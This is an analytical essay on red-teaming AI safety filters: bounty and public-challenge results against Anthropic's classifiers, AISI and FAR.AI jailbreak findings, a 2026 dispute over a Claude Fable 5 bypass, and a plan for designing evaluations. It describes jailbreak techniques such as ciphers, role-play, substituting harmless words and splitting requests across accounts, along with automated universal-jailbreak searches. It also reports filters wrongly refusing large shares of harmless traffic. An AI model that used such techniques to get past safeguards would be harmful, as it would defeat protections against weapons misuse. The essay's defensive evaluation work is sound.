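Before putting Constitutional Classifiers into a product, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype in which an input filter and an output filter guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, including university professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. They counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants tried to find one jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as a helpful-only model's average answer.

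The rules helped the attackers. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them, and for most of the programme they could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed and try again.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions at half detail, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best reports had mostly exploited the grading instead of the filters.

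The result depended on the choice of questions. Only four reports answered the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest. If there had been ten questions like the easiest one, the same participants might well have produced a universal jailbreak.

The bounty result also depended on a prototype filter that no company could sell, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The bounty therefore shows what a filter can withstand when its developer accepts a very large number of wrongful blocks. Participants also had no financial reason to look for a stronger attack, since they could earn the money with an answer that had half the detail.

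### What each filter contributed

Sharma and colleagues then ran a random tenth of the bounty's prompts on several versions of the system. This is one of the few published comparisons that separate the effect of the input filter from that of the output filter.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no filters | about 16% |
| Model with safety training, no filters | about 14% |
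| Model with safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Model with safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

A model with no training to refuse gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, compared with 14% for the safety-trained model. Sharma and colleagues think the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, so even a fully cooperative model would have answered a different, harmless question. Most of the prompts that failed on the safety-trained model would therefore have failed on any model, and safety training stopped only about one in eight of the prompts that could have worked.

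The low baseline also makes the 0.5% look better than it is. A fairer measure is the share of otherwise successful attacks that still worked with the filters in place, which was 0.5 out of 14, or about 4%. That is close to the figure of about 5% in the automated test of the improved classifiers, even though 86% of attacks there worked without filters. That baseline was higher because the researchers had removed any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

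The output filter stopped three quarters of the successful attacks that got past the input filter. That is a respectable share, considering the input filter had already removed the easier cases. These figures come from recorded prompts and don't show how the output filter would have done alone.

An improved version of the classifiers did even better than the prototype on these prompts, while refusing about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. But the participants had written the prompts to defeat the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may therefore favour the improved version.

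### A week open to the public

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Like the bounty, this demonstration tested the whole system. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions for five days, but four people did on the last two days, one of them with the universal jailbreak mentioned in the first section. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

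The most successful attackers used methods familiar from earlier sections, including ciphers, role-play and harmless words in place of sensitive ones.

The bounty had found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, and the demonstration found one in about 3,700. It is tempting to conclude that the prototype was stronger, and a filter that blocks 44% of ordinary traffic ought to be. But the numbers alone hardly support this. If participants discover universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is

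$$e^{-4720/3700} \approx 0.28$$

A bounty on a system no stronger than the one in the demonstration would therefore have produced no qualifying bypass more than a quarter of the time.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real service it could update them and investigate suspicious users. Both points are fair, but a real attacker isn't limited to seven days, and the successes came only at the end of the week.

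### The production system of 2026

Red-teamers attacked the final cascade built by Cunningham and colleagues while it guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this too tested the whole system. They made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is more than 110 an hour, which suggests that some red-teamers used scripts. The top reward in these later programmes was $35,000.

They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack answered all eight questions at half detail.

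Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of any system they evaluated. It had the lowest rate of discoveries, but that rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single discovery. In the bounty on the preceding version, a cascade of two classifiers without a probe, red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 on average, with about a 48% chance of one or none. The result is therefore consistent with the new system being exactly as robust as the old one. That would still be an achievement, since the new system needs only about an eighth of the computing.

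During the bounty on the two-classifier cascade, no single jailbreak got the guarded model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But a footnote in the same paper reports that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Relying on the bounty alone would have meant overestimating the filter. The paper does not report whether experts of the same calibre also attacked the final system. It thanks the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and FAR.AI for red-teaming "various versions", but does not specify which group tested which version. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the final bounty may therefore reflect who took part as much as how good the filter is.

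### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with a red team that attacks leading AI systems, often in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken systems gave prohibited information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have.

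AISI measures a system's resistance by how long AISI's experts take to find such a jailbreak. Some of the figures below come from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the red team's work.

| Comparison | Quicker to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
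| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first row shows a fortyfold difference, which AISI regards as real progress. Finding and applying an already public attack took 10 minutes, while inventing a new one took 7 hours. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and each row compares only a few systems, which AISI doesn't name.

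Seven hours is far less than the thousands of hours that Anthropic's participants spent. The two figures can't be compared directly because the systems and the pass marks differ, but differences between the attackers must explain part of the gap. AISI's red team had been breaking safeguards for two years, whereas the average active participant in Anthropic's first bounty spent 26 hours on it. We can't tell from the combined hours of people with very different skill how long the best of them would need. For a filter meant to stop non-experts from building weapons, the time a novice needs may be the more relevant number, at least until an expert publishes a working method.

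The second row shows how narrow the protection can be. Developers often build a filter for one kind of misuse, and it does nothing against the rest. This explains why a model can look very secure in its developer's report but very insecure on social media a day later. AISI also found uneven coverage within a single kind of misuse, where some malicious requests got an answer without any jailbreak.

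Filters do not improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in their robustness. AISI attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much work a company has put into its safeguards. That work does little for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because whoever runs the model can leave out the output filter.

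### What single verdicts miss

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. AISI directed the attack at the classifiers and graded the whole system's answers.

Such an attack is easy for defenders to notice because it takes hundreds of thousands of queries, many of which the classifiers block. A filter that judges each query separately ignores earlier blocks from the same source. A monitor that compares many queries can detect the pattern, allowing defenders to close the account long before the attack succeeds. AISI therefore recommends monitoring traffic in batches and doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough.

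AISI ran the attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and acknowledges that repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account closed. The result is therefore strong evidence against the classifiers but weaker evidence against the services that use them. How much weaker depends on how easily an attacker can open new accounts. Both companies have since added measures against this attack. AISI reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help.

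### Four models under the same attack

Testers use different questions and pass marks, so their results are hard to compare. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave heads, published a ranking of four models tested under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fast Feed, reposting a press report, adds that another AI model generated the jailbreaks automatically, and gives the number found for each model.

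| Model | Jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | under about $140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none | no universal jailbreak found below $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no universal jailbreak found below $14,000 |

The figure for Grok is inferred from FAR.AI's statement that costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The tests covered the safeguards that developers "actually ship", in the words of *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Gleave. They therefore tested whole systems, so the ranking doesn't show whether an input filter, an output filter or the model's own training stopped a given attack.

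The costs are more informative than the counts, which depend on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. A hundredfold difference in cost between products on sale in the same month fits AISI's view that robustness depends mainly on a company's effort. It also means that an attacker who will accept an answer from any model will go to the one that is cheapest to break.

The $14,000 is a lower limit for the kinds of attack FAR.AI ran. FAR.AI and other experts cautioned that the two models that held may still be vulnerable to more sophisticated jailbreaks with more complex interactions. It is also less than half of what Anthropic has offered for a universal jailbreak, so the expense would hardly deter a well-funded group. FAR.AI has red-teamed Anthropic's classifiers before, so Anthropic may have had the advantage of knowing some of its methods.

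The breadth of Fable 5's original filter also complicates the model's result. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it blocked almost all biology queries, including harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), dated August 7, announced a narrower classifier that reduced these blocks by about 85%. FAR.AI had published its ranking nine days earlier, so it must have tested the original filter. The 2025 prototype was similarly broad, refusing nearly half of all traffic.

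Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, retrained it and checked that it still generally blocks harmful requests and professional research that could be used for a weapon. The announcement gives no red-teaming results for the new version. Loosening a filter for harmless questions doesn't necessarily weaken it against attacks, if the new training data help it distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones more precisely. But the July result can't be assumed to hold for the August filter without a new test.

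### Claude Fable 5 and the export controls

Fable 5 had a more serious problem that summer than biology. Anthropic had released it on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners for defensive work on computer security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned, though, that narrower bypasses would turn up.

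Within days, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator published the screenshots described in the first section, which are hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic's statement does not name him but describes all the jailbreaks disclosed to the company by June 12 as harmless responses or minor findings.

The other claim came from Amazon. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, a digest of press reports, says that Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the model. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alerted senior officials on Thursday, June 11. Amazon was using the finished product, so its finding concerns the whole system. The published accounts do not establish whether the input check, the output check or both let the material through.

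At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a directive barring every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that customers lost access at about 10 p.m. that evening.

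Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Miami Herald reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested and approved the new safeguards before the controls were lifted.

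The 99% figure is recall on one known technique. It is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported fault, but it doesn't show how well the classifier detects versions of the technique reworked to evade it.

### Was it a serious bypass?

The government has said little publicly about its reasons for the order, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details. *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, says the order was reportedly issued because Amazon had described a jailbreak of Mythos 5 that threatened national security and because the White House worried about Chinese access to the model.

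There is a sensible argument for that worry, whether or not officials put it this way. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and only the safeguards separate the public version from the one for a few trusted partners. If a technique gets past those safeguards once, a cautious government might not want to wait to see what else it can reach.

Anthropic replies that the technique produced nothing dangerous. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic adds that if governments withdrew products over findings this narrow, developers could hardly release any new models.

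On the published evidence, Anthropic is probably right that the output itself did little harm, but its account changed. In its June 12 statement, it mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It first mentioned code for exploiting one of them in its June 30 post. As the first section noted, exploit development is among the things Fable 5's classifiers should block.

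It is less clear whether the same technique would have worked on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Reports of a more serious breach give no details that would contradict this. Amazon's report would be the best evidence, but outsiders can't read it. CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is about the filter in general and doesn't establish how far this one technique reached.

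### Agreeing on severity

The two sides had no common scale for the finding, and Anthropic proposed one soon afterwards. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic worked out with partners including Amazon, scores a jailbreak on capability gain, which the first section described, and on three other points:

- how many different offensive tasks it works on (breadth)
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
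- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

Assessors add up the scores and convert the total to one of five levels, from "informational" to "critical", each several times more serious than the one below. They may then raise the level but not lower it.

A score of zero on capability gain ends the assessment and makes the finding informational. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon case, any of several weaker models could have produced the same output, so the finding would seem to score zero on a scale the company wrote after the event. The criterion is still reasonable, because a filter that withholds what everyone can get elsewhere isn't protecting much, and without the criterion developers would spend time fixing trivial leaks.

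The rule has a weakness in cases like this one. Researchers who find a bypass often try it first on something easy, and may stop there because going further would be dangerous or illegal. If the easy result scores zero, the assessors never consider breadth, even though the same technique might work on much harder tasks. They can raise the level at their discretion, but someone first has to suspect that the technique works on harder tasks and test it. It would be safer to run that test before assigning the zero.

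The Frontier Model Forum's draft framework of November 2026 gives its top scope score only to jailbreaks that work across unrelated categories of attack. Amazon's technique, as publicly described, found software flaws and exploited one, so it would probably fall short of that score unless further tests showed that it works across such categories.

A common scale would let a company and a government give the same finding the same score only if they had the same evidence, which they apparently did not in June. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it had to rely on a report that it believed was the basis for the order but could not confirm. It has since promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to give them its new safeguards for independent testing. The forum's members are developers whose own models the framework would rate.

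## How should red-teaming be designed to test elicitation?

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Anthropic and the US government argued over Amazon's finding partly because nobody had agreed beforehand which attackers Fable 5's filter had to stop, or what counted as stopping them. A written plan can settle both questions before the first attack, when nobody yet knows which answers would favor them.

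### Name the attacker and the harm

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to start by turning their usage policy into a requirement and stating which attackers they have in mind. For example, "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) describes each risk by an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

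The school's version could be that a pupil with one account, no programming skills and a free evening must not be able to get seven or more of the ten answers. Testers would need to use two accounts if she has a friend to help her, and scripts if she has a brother who can program.

The choice of test also involves assumptions about the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that automated tests are broad and easy to repeat, but limited in how well they model the back-and-forth of real misuse. Goemans and colleagues recommend listing "defeaters", reasons the evidence might not support the claim. For the school, an obvious defeater is that the pupils who volunteer to attack the assistant may not be the ones who would cheat.

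### Choose questions that are safe to leak

A tester who extracts real weapons instructions causes the leak that the test was meant to help prevent. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave the participants in Anthropic's first bounty ten questions whose answers would not be hazardous in themselves. The school can similarly give its assistant a dummy exam with ten invented answers, so that a pupil who extracts them all learns nothing about the real exam.

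A substitute is only useful if it is about as hard to extract as the real content. Goemans and colleagues, writing about tests of a model's abilities, call these substitutes proxy tasks and ask developers for evidence that the proxies represent the real tasks. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a malicious user would need answered, because the bounty's questions varied so much in difficulty.

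*AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's full account of its July tests, describes an unusually careful selection of 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half are for technical content that is harmful whatever the stated purpose, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. Two outside specialists rated each technical request on whether it made scientific sense, how harmful it was, and whether someone could make it sound harmless without changing its substance. The specialists agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate industry uses many of the same procedures.

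FAR.AI also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Other testers should do the same, because if the system answers a request without a jailbreak, an answer with one isn't evidence of a bypass.

The tester should hold back some requests, since an attack refined on eight requests may work only on those eight. In FAR.AI's procedure, an attack that succeeds on at least four of eight requests in a domain must then succeed on half of 24 new ones. It counts as a universal jailbreak only if it succeeds on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain. Testing in stages also saves money, because running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests against four models would take 2.16 million attempts, while the first stage takes 240,000. The early stages reject few attacks that would qualify, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% passes the first stage about 97% of the time.

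### Test the system a user meets

CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, asked in comments on draft US guidance that red teams work in realistic deployment environments. Because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting on each major configuration separately.

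Testers should include the weakest settings that a user can select, because an attacker will use whichever setting works. FAR.AI ran most of its models at or near their highest reasoning level, where they are generally harder to jailbreak. That cautious choice helps avoid exaggerating a model's weakness, but a defender should test the lower levels too.

Testers then decide how much the attackers know, how long they have and what feedback they get. Telling participants which answers passed, as Anthropic did, gives them more help than a real non-expert would get. But it also shows them what the grader rewards, which may not be what a real attacker needs. Testers can show one group only what a user would see and give another group the grader's verdicts as well. They should also apply the normal bans to some accounts and exempt others, so that they can measure the filter's resistance separately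 from that of the whole service.

Some of the attacks must be adaptive. The Frontier Model Forum considers the changing interaction between human experts and the model a key element of red-teaming. FAR.AI's attacks are all static. They combine techniques from a list of 67, and even the follow-up messages are fixed in advance. Static attacks are easy to run by the thousand, but they can't show what someone could achieve by studying each blocked attempt and adjusting the next one.

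Attackers should also have time for long conversations and permission to split a request across conversations, accounts and days. The grader then needs to see everything that one person or team received, because grading each response separately would miss the pupil who combines two harmless hints into 42.

For every attempt, the tester records the prompt, the model's raw output, the filter's scores and the text that reached the user's device, with a timestamp for each. The tester has to capture the received text on the user's side, because a server's log may omit text that the server sent by mistake. The tester should also note which component stopped each attempt. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risky biology requests, the providers' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of runs reached the agents.

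### Compare four arms

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes tests of a model, a configured system, a set of safeguards and human performance, because each supports different conclusions. A tester can find out which part of a system fails by running the same attacks in four arrangements, or arms. The numbers here are invented.

| Arm | What the tester runs | Usable prohibited answers per 1,000 attacks |
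|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | No refusal training and no filter | 400 |
| Ordinary model | Refusal training but no filter | 240 |
| Filter on stored outputs | The filter, on the ordinary model's saved answers | 12 |
| Full system | The live product, with the same prompts | 30 |

Six hundred attacks failed even on the helpful-only model, presumably because the disguise had garbled or changed the question. Those failures are not evidence that refusal training or the filter works. Refusal training stopped 160 of the 400 attacks that could have worked, or 40%. The filter then caught 228 of the 240 harmful answers, or 95%.

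The live system should do at least as well as the filter alone, yet it leaked 30 answers instead of 12. The extra leaks suggest a failure in how answers are delivered, or that the live filter has different settings or receives less of the conversation. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because the model writes a new answer each time, so the tester should run each prompt several times. If the live system had leaked only five answers, an input filter would be a likely explanation, and the tester could confirm it by switching that filter off.

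People trying to beat a filter often change the question itself, as many of the bounty's participants seem to have done. A tester should therefore collect some attacks against the bare model and some against the full system, and report the two sets separately.

All of these arms replay fixed prompts, so none of them measures how attackers adapt. To measure that, the tester lets people attack the live system freely and reports how many reach the goal within the allotted time.

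### Add a harmless marker

The plan should also include the marker test from the section on delivery. The tester sets the filter to block a nonsense word, tries to get the word through every channel, and then repeats the test with the filter disconnected.

A few repetitions are enough to find a fault that occurs every time, but not an intermittent one. If a fault affects one answer in a hundred, 50 repetitions have a 61% chance of missing it, and 300 have a 5% chance. The test needs no experts, so 300 repetitions per channel cost very little.

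### Grade against a helpful-only answer

The school can grade a leak with its answer key. Answers about weapons can be partly right, and nobody has a complete key for them, so Sharma and colleagues generated rubrics. A helpful-only model answered each question several times. Another model picked out the specific, non-obvious points in each answer and kept those that most answers shared. It left out words from the question. An answer scores one mark for each point it contains, however often it repeats it.

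Suppose the secret were a bakery's bread recipe, and the rubric had 12 points for details such as the resting time and the oven temperature. If the helpful-only answers score 8 on average, the bounty's threshold is half of that, or 4. FAR.AI's threshold is half of all the points on the rubric, or 6. Two testers who both require "half the detail" may therefore disagree about the same answer.

The grader must decode an answer before scoring it, since even a perfect recipe in cipher contains none of the rubric's English phrases. Sharma and colleagues have one model read the attacker's prompt and write decoding instructions. A separate model, which doesn't see the prompt, applies them to the answer and is instructed not to add or correct anything. If the decoder had seen the prompt, it might fill in a missing step, and the grader would wrongly credit the attacker with it.

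### How participants earned points

Many of the best-scoring reports in Anthropic's first bounty owed their scores more to weaknesses in the grading than to bypassing the filters. Some participants reworded a harmful question as a harmless one. The filter rightly let the answer through, and the answer still matched part of the rubric. Other participants got very long answers that touched on many of the rubric's points but were mostly irrelevant detail. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these outputs were substantially less helpful than their scores suggested.

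Because attackers may reword a question, the grader should compare the answer with the original question instead of the attacker's version. Sharma and colleagues included such a check in their later automated tests, and FAR.AI scores the relevance of every answer separately.

To keep long answers from passing on length alone, the tester can score some long, harmless texts on the same subject. If a textbook chapter on bread gets 3 of the 12 points, a pass mark of 4 is too low. The rules can also require participants to mark a short passage that answers the question, since they haven't obtained a usable answer if they can't find it in their own transcripts. The grader can then ignore the rest.

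People should check a sample of the automatic verdicts without knowing what they were. FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers and found that its automatic graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If *p* is an attack's true success rate, *m* the share of successes that the grader misses and *w* the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then

$$\text{measured rate} = p(1 - m) + (1 - p)w$$

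Given the error rates of FAR.AI's graders, an attack that always worked would score about 76%, just above the 75% required of a universal jailbreak. In biology, the graders missed 33% of successes and counted no failures as successes, so the same attack would score 67% and fall short. Grader errors may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. They can't fully explain it, because ten attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did pass in biology. The graders probably miss fewer of the detailed answers that strong jailbreaks produce.

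The error rates may be too low. FAR.AI relabelled only the 84 answers on which the graders and the human labellers had disagreed, which raised agreement from 86% to 89%. It did not recheck the answers on which they agreed, so the error rates leave out any mistakes that both had made.

### Choose the measures

The attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes. If 10 of 100 attacks work and the tester adds 900 that fail, the rate falls from 10% to 1% even though the filter hasn't changed.

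Cunningham and colleagues report high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which adjusts for differences in the effort spent on each system. But a query is a poor unit of effort, since a script can send a thousand trivial variations in the time an expert spends on one.

Hours are a closer measure of the effort an attack takes a person. They are easy to miscount, though, because the average discovery time usually includes only the people who succeeded. Suppose ten pupils attack the school's assistant. One succeeds after two hours, and nine give up after five hours each. The average discovery time is two hours, but the group spent 47 hours for one success. The tester should report both figures.

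Money is a natural measure for automated attacks. FAR.AI multiplies the price of one attempt by the number of attempts spent on each attack and the number of attacks tried before one succeeds, then corrects for near-duplicates. For Grok 4.5, the average cost of a universal jailbreak was about $58. Such estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and spends carefully. For cyberattacks on Gemini, the estimate is $581 if the attacker tries each attack on eight requests before testing it fully, and about $6,200 otherwise. The models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

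A filter that blocks everything would score well on all these measures, so the tester also needs to measure the share of harmless users the system refuses at the same settings. Scale Labs reports an over-refusal score next to each model's risk score. *BioSecBench-Refusal* pairs hidden threats with routine research requests, and argues that an open consumer assistant and a platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

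### What no successes in 1,000 attacks means

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 attacks at random from some large collection and none works. If the true success rate for that collection is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, at 95% confidence, makes that chance 5%:

$$(1 - p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

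If 1,000 attacks all fail, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 0.3%. At that rate, someone who drew another 1,000 attacks from the same collection would still have a 95% chance of at least one success. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the tester would need 300,000 attacks without a success.

The rule also assumes that the attacks are independent. If the 1,000 attacks are 50 ideas worded 20 ways each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, then *n* is 50 and the limit is about 6%.

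Most importantly, the limit applies only to the kind of attack in the collection. In FAR.AI's results, for example, 6.3% of 1,000 random combinations of its 67 techniques were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and 1.8% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When one experienced red-teamer put together 500 combinations from the same techniques, the rates rose to 77% for Grok and 46% for Gemini, with no change to either model.

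When FAR.AI finds no bypass, it uses the rule of three to estimate a minimum cost, which is how it got the figure of about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok and Gemini have the same minimum in biology, the only domain where it found no bypass for them. The figure therefore depends more on the size of FAR.AI's search than on the strength of any particular safeguard, and someone who searches differently may find a bypass for less.

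### Compare the published standards

AISI's principles set out a process but no pass mark. The developer first states the requirements, then describes its safeguards, including any that keep attackers off the system and any that keep the protection working over time. The developer then gathers evidence, which can come from red-teaming the whole system or its parts, from stored test sets or from automated attacks. AISI wants third parties to produce this evidence or at least assess it. Finally, the developer plans regular reassessments and argues in writing that the safeguards are sufficient. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of such an argument, called a safety case.

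FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is much narrower and easier to fail. It requires that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably gets a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says that failing shows a developer hasn't adopted defences that competitors already use, but passing doesn't show that a model is secure. The standard covers only harmful answers, so a model that refused every request would pass.

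GovAI's report recommends giving false-positive rates on harmless prompts alongside results on shared benchmarks. It also recommends that developers report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. But it describes its framework as preliminary.

A developer could reasonably use all three, with FAR.AI's standard as an entry test, AISI's process for the main evaluation and GovAI's list for the published report. None of them specifies how many hours of adaptive attack are enough. The number probably has to depend on the potential harm. For example, a school can accept a much weaker result than a company whose model can explain weapons chemistry.

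### Bounties, expert teams and automated search

A paid bounty brings in many people with different habits, and it can be cheap. Anthropic's first bounty paid out $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. But participants work for the prize, so they stop when they reach the threshold for payment, and people with the best methods may not apply. Experts who did not take part in a later Anthropic bounty found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed.

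An expert team can go deeper, but its members may all overlook the same thing. Automated search covers far more combinations and is easy to repeat after a change. FAR.AI found that random search and expert choice did best against the same models and domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten pairs of model and domain. It concludes that expert guidance strengthens attacks on known weak points but doesn't reveal different ones. The test was unlikely to show otherwise, because the expert had to use the same list of techniques and spread them evenly over the same 23 basic strategies.

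The correlation suggests using automated search first to find the weak domains, then having experts attack those domains with their own methods, and finally using a bounty to look for anything both missed.

### Disclose safely and test again

People who find a jailbreak need a safe way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe reporting channels that differ between companies and non-disclosure agreements that suppress publication. Looking for harmful outputs also breaks developers' usage policies, and the legal protection companies promise security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. A red-teaming plan should therefore give testers written permission in advance, name one person who receives reports, and set a date after which the finder may publish a summary.

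The summary can leave out the method. FAR.AI sent its full report to the developers before publication and removed operational details from the public version. Governments, safety institutes and established researchers can request the full report.

A red-teaming result applies to one version of a system. AISI's principles call for regular reassessment and count the discovery of new ways around safeguards as a significant change, even if the developer has altered nothing. An update can also strengthen safeguards in one domain and weaken them in others. When Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, the ten expert-built universal jailbreaks in biology disappeared, but FAR.AI found as many or more in each of the other four domains.

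After every change to the model, the filter, its threshold or the delivery software, the tester can replay all earlier successful attacks, the marker tests and the harmless questions. This takes hours instead of weeks. A replay only shows whether earlier bypasses still work, so a major change also needs a new round of live attacks.

### A sample plan for the exam assistant

1. Requirement. A pupil with one friend, two accounts and two weeks must not obtain seven or more of the ten answers. The assistant may wrongly block at most 5 of 1,000 ordinary homework questions.
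2. Targets. The teachers load a dummy exam with ten invented answers that pupils can't guess, and give the filter the matching key. They tell the attackers about six questions and keep four back for the final check.
3. System. Attackers use the normal app on school tablets and at home, with every setting that pupils can change. The school suspends no accounts during the first week and applies its usual rules in the second.
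4. Attackers. Thirty pupils compete for a prize, in pairs if they like. The computing teacher and two former pupils work as the expert team. A script sends 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a written list of techniques.
5. Attempts. Everyone may change methods after a block, hold long conversations and split questions between days and accounts.
6. Records. The school saves each prompt, the raw answer, the filter's verdict and a recording of the pupil's screen.
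7. Arms. A teacher replays the scripted attacks on the assistant with its rule and filter removed, with the rule but no filter, and on the full system. She also runs the filter on the saved answers from the second of these runs. The assistant without its rule stands in for a helpful-only model.
8. Delivery. The filter blocks a nonsense word. The teacher has the assistant write it 300 times in chat and 300 times in shared files, then disconnects the filter and confirms that no answers arrive.
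9. Grading. A teacher who hasn't seen the key receives everything that a pair obtained, including any code they agreed with the assistant, and writes down the answers she can work out. A colleague compares them with the key. A list of possible answers counts as a failure.
10. Report. The school publishes the number of pairs that reached seven answers, the total hours per success, the results of all four arms and the number of harmless questions blocked. If no scripted attack works, it reports a rate below about 0.3% for attacks from that list.
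11. Decision. Any leaked answer leads to a repair and a replay of every saved attack. If a pair reaches seven answers, the school repeats the whole test after the repair. If that happens twice, the teachers take the exam out of the assistant.
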